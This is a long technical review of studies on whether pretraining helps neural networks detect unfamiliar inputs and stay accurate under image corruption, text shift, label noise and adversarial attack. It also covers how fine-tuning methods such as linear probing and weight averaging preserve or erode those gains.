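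To measure human performance, one of Fort and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. That person scored about 96% without training examples, but with everyday knowledge of things like cats and trucks. Fort and colleagues compare this knowledge to the familiarity a transformer gains from broad pretraining.

In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the researchers tested the effect of such familiarity. They froze ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10, and used confidence to detect three sets of unknown images. One set, ImageNet-30, shows classes from the pretraining data, though not the same pictures. The other two show species and scenes that ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include. The last column repeats the ImageNet-30 test after full fine-tuning. BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2 are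 self-supervised methods, and the figures are AUROCs in percent:

| Pretraining | ImageNet classes | Other species | Other scenes | ImageNet classes, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 95.8 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 97.1 |
| BYOL | 86.0 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| SwAV | 81.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

After pretraining with labels, the network detected the ImageNet classes 6 to 8 points better than the other images, as one would expect if prior exposure inflates the test result. After pretraining with SwAV or MoCo v2, however, it detected them 4 to 9 points worse. Some of these differences may come from the content of the pictures, since objects, species and scenes differ in other ways besides whether they appear in ImageNet.

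Miyai and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each method arranges features. Pretraining with labels pulls pictures of the same class together, so a class that is new to the task still forms a compact group, usually away from the known classes. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't force pictures of a class together, so some pictures of a new class can land among those of a known class. CLIP, pretrained on 400 million images and captions, did worst with a new last layer, at 61.1% on the ImageNet classes.

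Fort and colleagues' best networks were pretrained with labels on a collection that includes the unknown classes, the setup most likely to benefit from prior exposure. It is unclear how much the networks benefited, because they were then fully fine-tuned, and in Miyai and colleagues' test full fine-tuning reduced the gap between labelled pretraining and MoCo v2 from 26 points to 4.

Miyai and colleagues treat the small, blurry CIFAR images as unfamiliar to a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, even when the classes match. By that standard, the near test would involve little overlap. But their frozen network, pretrained with labels, classified 90.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with only a new last layer, so what it had learned about those classes carried over to small images.

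Two other experiments show that including a class in the pretraining data isn't enough for a model to reliably identify it as outside the task. Fort and colleagues added one labelled example of each of the ten unknown CIFAR-10 classes to the training data for a new last layer, and the AUROC rose from 96.2% to 98.7%. They also tested CLIP without fine-tuning. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, it had an AUROC of 69.5%, although its pretraining data must have contained many cats and trucks. When they added the names of the CIFAR-10 classes as possible answers, the AUROC rose to 94.7%.

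A suitable distance score can make better use of pretrained features. Miyai and colleagues measured the distance from each test image to nearby training images in the frozen network's features. This detected almost all the ImageNet pictures, with an AUROC of at least 99.99% for every pretraining method tested. However, the known images were enlarged CIFAR pictures and the unknown ones were sharp photographs, so the score may partly have detected sharpness. On CIFAR-100 images, which were equally blurry, its AUROC was only 77% to 84%, worse than that of confidence. A fairer test used full-sized photographs of known objects from another dataset, Caltech-101. The distance score reached 96% to 98% on this test, compared with 85% to 98% for confidence, and MoCo v2 gained the most.

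### Bacteria from later years

Fort and colleagues' second experiment, which uses 250-letter DNA sequences from bacteria, avoids the overlap with the test classes. The ten known classes are bacteria discovered before 2011, and the 60 unknown classes are bacteria discovered after 2016. The researchers pretrained a BERT-style transformer to fill in hidden letters, which requires no class labels, and then fine-tuned it to tell the ten known classes apart.

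| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, from scratch | 85.9 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 89.8 | 73.5 | 77.5 |

The reported rise from 66% to 77% uses whichever score, confidence or distance, worked better for each network. When both networks use the same score, the gain is about 8 points with confidence and 13 with distance.

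The pretraining data contained none of the 60 test classes, so recognising them from pretraining can't explain the gain. The data did include unlabelled sequences from 60 other unknown kinds, discovered between 2011 and 2016, because the researchers added the validation data to improve performance. They also used the validation data, with its unknown kinds marked, to choose which version of each network to test. Pretraining exposed the transformer to much more bacterial variety than the ten known kinds provide, which may be how it helped. A user with unlabelled data from the field could also pretrain on it, but that is a more favourable situation than having no examples of unknown bacteria.

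This experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because it compares a pretrained transformer with a convolutional baseline. Training a transformer from scratch on the ten known kinds would show how much of the gain comes from the architecture.

### Tests on the scale of ImageNet

In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 public classifiers that recognise the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They took unknown classes from ImageNet-21k, after removing any that were the same as a known class or contained one. For each classifier, they sorted the unknown classes from lowest to highest average confidence and picked groups of 1,000 classes at 11 levels of difficulty, so each classifier has its own hardest classes. They used different pictures to set the levels and to measure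 detection.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were better at detecting inputs of an unknown kind than otherwise identical networks without that pretraining. Pretraining helped most at the easier difficulty levels, and at the four easiest it helped more than distillation did. At the hardest level, every classifier was close to guessing. One of the hardest classes is the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, a known class. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs.

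These pairs are well matched in design and training, but the unknown classes come from ImageNet-21k, the collection used for pretraining. The pretrained networks had already learned to recognize many of them, possibly from some of the same pictures. Galil and colleagues don't discuss this overlap, and their result can't show whether the pretrained networks would detect a class missing from ImageNet-21k equally well. The pretrained networks were also trained with more computation than the ImageNet-only ones.

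Accuracy also explains part of the pattern. Across all the classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.6 to 0.73 at all but the two hardest levels. Among the most accurate fifth of classifiers, it was 0.34 to 0.43.

Another error in such benchmarks works against pretrained networks. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 pictures from each of the common test sets and found that many contain a known ImageNet class. The share was 59.5% in a set of scenes from Places, 41.6% in SSB-hard and 38.2% in Galil and colleagues' set. One picture shows a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a failure, while a ResNet-50 wrongly answered "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. If pretraining makes a network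 better at recognising known objects, such pictures will hide some of its benefit.

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures from 64 classes, and checked each picture by hand for known objects. They confirmed that pretraining on larger datasets generally helps detection, especially with scores that use the features before the last layer, but found that the type of pretraining strongly affects the results. Many of the detection scores did not consistently beat plain confidence.

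This is better evidence for pretraining than Galil and colleagues' comparison, because 35 of the 64 classes come from a collection of species chosen to be absent from ImageNet-21k. But that choice relied on class names, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 57% of the original collection's pictures showed one of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They removed such pictures from NINCO but did not check for the other 20,000 or so classes in ImageNet-21k, so some overlap with the pretraining data probably remains.

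*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large public benchmark, uses both NINCO and SSB-hard as near cases for ImageNet. All 980 unknown classes in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21k, so pretraining on that dataset covers all of them, but it covers far fewer of the unknown classes in NINCO. An average over the two sets combines these different tests. When a method trains on examples of unknown images, Zhang and colleagues forbid overlap between those examples and the test classes, because detection could otherwise become ordinary classification. Large-scale pretraining can create the same problem, but they allow CLIP and DINOv2 as exceptions to the rule that networks train only on the known classes.

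A cleaner experiment could start from ImageNot, a test from *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) that uses 266 ImageNet classes as known and another 266 as unknown. Because both groups come from the same source, a detector can't separate them by sharpness or collection method. The split also leaves 468 ImageNet classes for pretraining. One network could be pretrained on those, and a second on the same number of pictures with the unknown classes included. A third could be trained from scratch on the known classes for as long as each of the others trained in total. The gap between the first two would measure the effect of seeing the unknown classes in pretraining, and the gap between the first and third would measure what pretraining adds when those classes are new to the network.

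## Does pretraining protect accuracy on corrupted images and unfamiliar text?

A blurred photograph of a dog or a film review from a new website still belongs to one of the classifier's classes, unlike the unknown inputs in OOD detection, so the classifier should label it correctly. Pretrained networks usually classify such inputs more accurately than networks trained from scratch. For images, however, altering the training pictures can help even more, and most comparisons on text change the network's design as well as its pretraining.

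### How ImageNet-C scores damage

The 15 types of damage in ImageNet-C, the corruption test by Hendrycks and Dietterich, fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which imitate dim light and faulty bits.
- **Blur:** poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

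The corruptions have five severity levels, ranging from negligible to strong enough to make the image almost unrecognisable. Researchers are not allowed to train on these corruptions, but they can tune their methods on four extra types, such as spatter.

Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on undamaged images. The corruption error and its relative version are

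$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} \qquad \text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s} (E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}})}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the first score over the 15 types. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100%.

Suppose AlexNet's error is 40% on clean images and averages 80% on blurred ones. Blur raises one network's error from 24% to 60% and another's from 14% to 50%. Their corruption errors are 75% (60/80) and 62.5% (50/80), but both have a relative score of 90% (36/40) because blur adds 36 points to each network's error. The second network's corruption error is lower only because its error on clean images is lower.

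This happened between AlexNet and ResNet-50. Clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative score rose to 105%. A network's design can also reduce the drop itself. ResNeXt-50's clean error was only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its relative score was 88.6%.

### Pretraining against data augmentation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, compared it with pretraining. They used two kinds of augmentation. AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes each picture through a network built to compress or sharpen images, after scrambling some of that network's weights and internal signals. Neither uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C. All figures are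 in percent:

| Network | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 22.4 | 65.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50, both augmentations | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, from scratch | 20.7 | 66.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on a billion Instagram images | 17.8 | 51.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, both augmentations | 20.1 | 44.5 |

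Pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k lowered its clean error by 1.5 points and its mCE, which measures error on corrupted images relative to AlexNet's, by 10.9. AlexNet misclassifies at least 43.5% of images under every corruption, so ResNet-50's error on corrupted images fell by at least 4.7 points. At most a third of that gain comes from better accuracy on clean images, and the rest comes from losing less accuracy when images are corrupted.

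AugMix achieved nearly the same result as pretraining with no extra images. The two augmentations together gave about twice the improvement of pretraining, though they slightly raised error on clean images. On ResNeXt-101, they also beat pretraining on about 1,000 times as much labelled data. The study doesn't report results for a network with both pretraining and augmentation, so it doesn't show whether combining them would give a larger gain.

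Pretraining also helped unevenly. These are ResNet-50's average corruption errors for each group, in percent:

| | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82 | 81 | 69 | 78 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 63 | 74 | 64 | 63 |
| AugMix | 67 | 67 | 64 | 64 |
| Both augmentations | 45 | 56 | 55 | 56 |

Pretraining helped a lot with noise, pixelation and contrast, but less with frost, brightness and elastic stretching, where it lowered each score by only four points. Some of the gain may also come from the training recipe. The pretrained ResNet-50 appears to be one of Kolesnikov and colleagues' BiT networks, which use different normalisation from an ordinary ResNet-50.

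Augmentation can't replace pretraining on every test set. On ImageNet-A, the set of undamaged but difficult photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%, while both augmentations together raised it only to 3.9%.

### More images or more training?

A pretrained network has had more training as well as more images. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the effects of the two. They pretrained networks on five subsets of ImageNet-21k, ranging from 1.28 million to 13 million images, for five lengths of time. They then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-C and several other shifted datasets.

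Training a large ResNet on the largest subset for the longest time, rather than on the smallest subset for the shortest time, cut its error on shifted data by a relative 20% to 30%. An error of 50%, for example, would fall to between 35% and 40%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images improved much less, so the networks lost less accuracy under shift.

Longer training did not make up for having fewer images. With any subset smaller than the full 13 million, 1.12 million training steps gave lower accuracy than 457,000 steps. On the smallest subset, the longer run made about 900 passes over the data, compared with 360 for the shorter one, and the researchers suspect overfitting. But on subsets of JFT, the larger collection, the longest training often still helped, even with 1 million images. All these networks had some pretraining, so the experiment measures the effect of more pretraining, not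 how pretraining compares with a random start.

Longer training may even harm a network's first layers. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared a ResNet-18's internal descriptions of clean images with its descriptions of damaged copies. In the first layers, the two were most alike early in training and then drifted apart. The researchers tried to keep the early state in a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet:

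| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 90 passes | 39.2% |
| Freezing the first layers early | 42.5% |
| Returning the first layers to an earlier state | 43.1% |
| Returning them, with strong augmentation | 46.5% |

So although training longer from scratch closed the gap in object detection, it may not close it on corrupted images. But a network trained from scratch can become more robust without outside data or higher accuracy on clean images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports another method that does this. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to an average of 35.4% over eight runs, while accuracy on clean images fell from 69.2% to about 68.4%.

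### Familiar damage

Images from the web are often blurred or heavily compressed. A network pretrained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already learned from similar damage. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are now familiar to networks trained on web-scale data, so high scores there can't show whether these networks would cope with new damage. It introduces six distortions designed to be rare even in web collections, which proved difficult for current models, including Gemini and GPT-4o.

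The same doubt applies to the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures. That pretraining still helps on images with ordinary blur, but it may not help with a new kind of sensor fault.

Gains on artificial blur seem to carry over to real blur. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tests this on 1,000 blurry photographs collected from Flickr. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch got 58.7% of them wrong, the pretrained one 54.8%, and the one with both augmentations 51.7%. ResNet-152, a deeper network trained from scratch, did about as well as the pretrained ResNet-50, at 54.3%. With only 1,000 photographs, differences of a point or less mean little.

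### Text from new sources

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) built tests of unfamiliar text from seven datasets. Two contain film reviews, and the others cover restaurant reviews, product reviews, sentence similarity, reading comprehension, and whether one sentence implies another. The researchers trained each model on one source or type of text and tested it on another.

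They compared BERT, RoBERTa and related transformers with three older designs. A bag-of-words model looks at which words occur and ignores their order. A convolutional network slides filters over short runs of words. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The table shows four of the shifts. The film review figures are accuracies in percent, and the similarity figures are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100:

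| Training → test | Bag of words | LSTM | Convolutional | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expert film reviews → long amateur ones | 80.6 → 73.9 | 87.5 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Long amateur film reviews → short expert ones | 85.9 → 78.3 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Similarity, image captions → video captions | 39.7 → 4.4 | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
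| Similarity, headlines → other news sentences | 26.8 → 10.1 | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

The second row is the clearest evidence of a smaller drop, because the convolutional network and BERT Base started within a point of each other, but the convolutional network lost 8 points and BERT Base lost about 4. With the two datasets swapped, both models lost about 4 points, so BERT Base's advantage came entirely from its higher starting accuracy. The largest differences are in sentence similarity, where the LSTM's predictions for news sentences had no useful relation to the human ratings.

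Under mild shifts, pretraining made little difference to how much accuracy fell. The researchers trained models on reviews of American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese restaurants and tested them on the other three kinds. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the LSTM, the convolutional network, BERT Base and RoBERTa all lost between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Only the simpler models lost more, such as the bag-of-words model, which lost 2.5 points.

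In all these comparisons, architecture and pretraining changed together. BERT is a transformer and much larger than the older networks, and the study includes no transformer trained from random weights. As in Desai and Durrett's comparison, the older networks also used pretrained word vectors. One set, GloVe, was trained on about 840 billion words and word pieces, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT, so the amount of pretraining text can't explain BERT's advantage by itself. The researchers suggest that BERT's self-supervised training may help, but they didn't test this separately.

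### Size, variety and unfamiliar topics

Making BERT larger did not reduce the loss of accuracy. When the text changed from headlines to other news sentences, correlation fell by 24.7 points for BERT Large and 17.1 for BERT Base. Compressing BERT seemed to make the loss worse. DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, lost 10.2 points on reading comprehension when the news source changed from CNN to the Daily Mail, while BERT Base lost 6.6.

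RoBERTa's performance usually dropped less than BERT Large's, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining text. On the same change of news source, BERT Large lost 7.4 points and RoBERTa gained 0.7. But RoBERTa was also pretrained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied text.

The team also tested whether low confidence could reveal text that wasn't a film review at all. They trained classifiers on short film reviews, then gave them newsgroup posts, image captions and other unrelated text. The table shows averages over five sources. The false alarm rate is the share of real reviews that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unrelated text:

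| Model | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| LSTM (word2vec vectors) | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional (GloVe vectors) | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| BERT Base | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 88.7% | 43.0% |

On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17%, so it was usually more confident about them than about film reviews. The pretrained transformers were much better at telling the two apart, but even the best of them would flag almost a third of real reviews as unfamiliar. As with accuracy, this result doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the transformer design.

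### Flipped labels are a different test

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested the effect of label noise rather than unfamiliar text, so their findings only appear to contradict these results. They flipped between 0% and 90% of the training labels in the two film review datasets and left the test labels correct. The test text came from the same source as the training text.

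The study's main score, MRAP, is higher for models whose accuracy changes less as the share of flipped labels changes. The LSTMs scored 245, simple models such as word averages 136, transformers 110 and convolutional networks 87. The score ignores how accurate a model was to begin with, so a classifier that always guessed would look extremely robust. In one of the study's tables, flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points for a model that sums word vectors and by 6.2 points for RoBERTa, but RoBERTa was still more accurate, at 88.7% versus 80.5%.

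The evidence on accuracy is also inconsistent. In that table, BERT Large and RoBERTa have the highest maximum accuracy at 30% flips. In a second table, RoBERTa reaches only 69.8% at the same noise level, well below the best LSTM's 82.9%. The difference may come from the two datasets, but the study doesn't explain it.

Label flips are also a harsh form of noise when there are only two classes, because every mislabeled example in a class gets the same wrong label. When 50% of the labels are flipped, they carry no information. Above 50%, the task is the original one with the class names swapped, and accuracy recovers.

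Mishra and colleagues also tried to find the flipped labels by training simple classifiers on RoBERTa's features and looking for examples the classifiers got wrong. This failed because flipped labels were as common among easy examples as among hard ones. Tänzer and colleagues had found nearly all the wrong labels in their BERT experiment by looking for examples with high loss. Pretrained features can therefore help find wrong labels, but how well this works depends on the task and the method.

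### Adversarial robustness since 2019

In their 2019 study, Hendrycks and colleagues improved robustness to adversarial attacks only by using adversarial training during pretraining too, so the gain can't be attributed to ordinary pretraining.

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) also found that adversarial robustness can carry over from one dataset to another. The researchers adversarially trained an ImageNet network until it correctly classified 27% of images under attack. They then retrained only its last layer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the new classifier kept most of that robustness. With more CIFAR data, adversarial fine-tuning on the new task worked better.

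Training a model to resist adversarial attacks doesn't necessarily make it robust to ordinary image corruption. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) of 94.0%, compared with 76.7% for a normally trained ResNet-50. On the fog and contrast corruptions, the adversarially trained model did worse than AlexNet.

Weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* therefore introduced AutoAttack, which tries four attacks on each image and counts a failure if any of them works. Almost all of the more than 50 defended networks tested in that paper scored lower than their developers had reported. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity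 to its variety of attacks, fixed settings and automatic checks that an attack has run for long enough.

The 2019 network held up fairly well, with 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but by 2024 the best CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack for its rankings, had passed 70%. They trained on many millions of images from diffusion models, which learn to generate new images similar to their training data. Some of these diffusion models had learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the gain required no outside photographs.

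Generated images supply the extra training data that the 2019 study took from ImageNet, so a network no longer needs pretraining to get it.

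## How much of the gain does fine-tuning remove?

Most of the pretrained networks compared so far were fine-tuned before testing. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on data like the task's training data, but it also overwrites part of what the network learned in pretraining. If that part made the network robust or well calibrated, its advantage over a network trained from scratch shrinks.

### How a new last layer distorts the features

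Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain the damage with a simple linear network. Its first part, $B$, turns an input $x$ into features, and its last layer, $v$, turns the features into the output $v^{\top}Bx$. Pretraining supplies $B$, but $v$ starts at random because the task is new. If the right output for a training example is $y$, gradient descent changes $B$ by an amount proportional to

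$$(y - v^{\top}Bx)\; v\, x^{\top}$$

The first factor is the network's error, which is usually large at the start because the last layer is random, so the early updates to $B$ are large too. Because of the last factor, $B$ changes only in directions that occur in the training inputs, so an input perpendicular to all of them keeps its pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

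Suppose each input is two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is their sum. Pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$, so the last layer only needs to multiply it by 1. But in the task's training data, $x_2$ is always 0.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed, learns the multiplier 1, and is right on every input. Full fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the feature together. Starting from a multiplier of 0 and taking very small steps, it ends with a multiplier of 0.79 and the feature $1.27x_1 + x_2$. The output is then $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, which is perfect on the training data but wrong whenever $x_2$ is nonzero. Starting from a multiplier of 3, it ends with the output $x_1 + 2.85x_2$, which is much further from the correct $x_1 + x_2$.

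Kumar and colleagues prove that when the pretrained features are perfect and the last layer starts at random, full fine-tuning has some error throughout training in directions the training data doesn't cover, so early stopping can't remove this error. They also prove that when the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on familiar data, because it can correct the features for that data.

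### Training the last layer first

If the multiplier in the example starts at 1, the error is zero and nothing moves. This suggests a remedy in two steps: use linear probing to find a good last layer, then fine-tune the whole network from there. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts, using networks pretrained with CLIP or with MoCo, a self-supervised method. They chose the training settings on familiar data only. The accuracies are in percent:

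| Test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Linear probing, then full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, average of six tasks | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted data, average of ten tests | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close copy | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Some kinds of animal → other kinds | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
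| ImageNet → artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet → difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |

A later study of fine-tuning, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), lists the two-step results for the ImageNet tests.

The last three rows account for most of the seven-point gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing. On the other seven tests, linear probing leads by only 1.2 points on average, and full fine-tuning does better on the two mildest shifts. Linear probing's lead also depends on the quality of the features. With an older version of MoCo, full fine-tuning reached 71% on the new kinds of animal, while linear probing reached 66%.

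Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the gap. Kumar and colleagues stopped each run when it performed best on the shifted data, which a real user couldn't do, and linear probing still beat fine-tuning, 67.1% to 61.3%.

The evidence for uneven distortion in real networks is weaker. On the animal task, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but only by 11%, while the linear theory predicts that features outside the training directions don't move at all. The two-step method moved both kinds of features about one-eighteenth as far. It may work mainly because it keeps the whole network close to its pretrained state.

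*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found the opposite ranking when it compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six styles of image, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing had the lowest robustness score under shift, 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73%. The six strategies other than linear probing differed little. This result is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' theory if the pretrained features suit the tasks poorly, but nobody can tell in advance whether a given set of features is good enough. Together, the two studies suggest that freezing the features sometimes improves robustness a great deal and sometimes reduces it.

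### Robustness that peaks and then fades

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass over the training data. They fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1. They also trained BiT networks on ImageNet and tested them on three distribution-shifted datasets.

The pretrained networks' effective robustness rose and then fell during fine-tuning. By the end, it had disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes. Networks trained from random starting weights had no significant effective robustness at any point, even though on CIFAR-10 they trained for 250 passes through the data and the pretrained ones for 100.

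Larger and more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks, while an extra round of training on a narrower dataset lowered them. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k, then the 1,000-class ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 peaked about a point lower than those that skipped the middle step.

Feature distortion can't be the whole cause of the decline. When Andreassen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with six network designs, training only the last layer, effective robustness rose and fell in much the same way. The pretrained BiT networks also had frozen features throughout. Since the features could not change in these runs, the new last layer must have learned to use them in a way that suited the training data better than the shifted data.

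Preserving accuracy on the pretraining task didn't help either. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but didn't raise the network's effective robustness.

### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a remedy that needs no extra training. CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures before any fine-tuning, so they took its original weights $\theta_0$ and its fully fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and mixed them:

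$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each weight is the average of its values before and after. The table gives accuracies in percent for a large CLIP network. The last column shows effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 in percentage points, calculated from the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted through standard ImageNet models:

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | ImageNet-V2 | Effective robustness on V2 |
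|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| Last layer only | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | +0.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | −0.1 |
| Weights averaged | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | +1.8 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 6.3 points but erased the effective robustness there, because a standard network with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to do just as well. Training only the last layer erased nearly all of it too, as in Andreassen and colleagues' experiments. Full fine-tuning lowered average accuracy over all five shifted sets by 4.8 points, while training only the last layer lowered it by 0.8. Freezing the features thus protected accuracy on the larger shifts, as Kumar and colleagues would predict, but did not preserve CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-V2, the mildest shift.

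Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights beat both models on ImageNet and on the shifted test sets. On six further shifts, it beat full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and it lost at most 0.3 points on familiar data. Wortsman and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the length of training and a penalty on distance from the original weights, but none of these matched averaging.

Mixing the weights of two networks trained from different random starting weights normally gives a network no better than an untrained one. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning stays in a region where accuracy remains high all along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. When the two networks differ only in the last layer, mixing their weights is the same as mixing their raw scores. In that case, the networks make different mistakes, and the original tends to be more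 confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on familiar images, so each tends to determine the combined prediction where it is better.

The method needs a pretrained network that can already do the task. For networks that can't, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages the linear-probed network with the one from Kumar and colleagues' two-step method. A network trained from scratch has no useful starting point to average with, so only pretraining makes this gain possible.

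### How confidence moves

In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, Guande He, Chen and Zhu (2023) asked whether fine-tuning also damages calibration. They first tested RoBERTa on its pretraining task, filling in hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, its ECE was between 2.7% and 7.5% on seven text collections. With half hidden, far more than in pretraining, its ECE was still between 4.3% and 10.1%.

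They then fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise duplicate questions. During training, its confidence rose steadily on familiar questions, pairs of tweets and encyclopaedia text, although the task makes no sense for encyclopaedia text. The model was most confident on the encyclopaedia text throughout, reaching nearly 100% after three passes through the training data. It was less accurate on the tweets than on the questions, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy was larger on the tweets.

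Guande He and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. But the comparison is loose, because filling in words and recognising duplicates are different tasks, and the new last layer had no earlier calibration to lose. A theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that text-generating networks trained with the cross-entropy loss will be well calibrated after pretraining or ordinary fine-tuning, but not after reinforcement learning. Both of RoBERTa's training stages used that loss. The small fine-tuning dataset is a likelier cause, because a large network can fit it almost completely.

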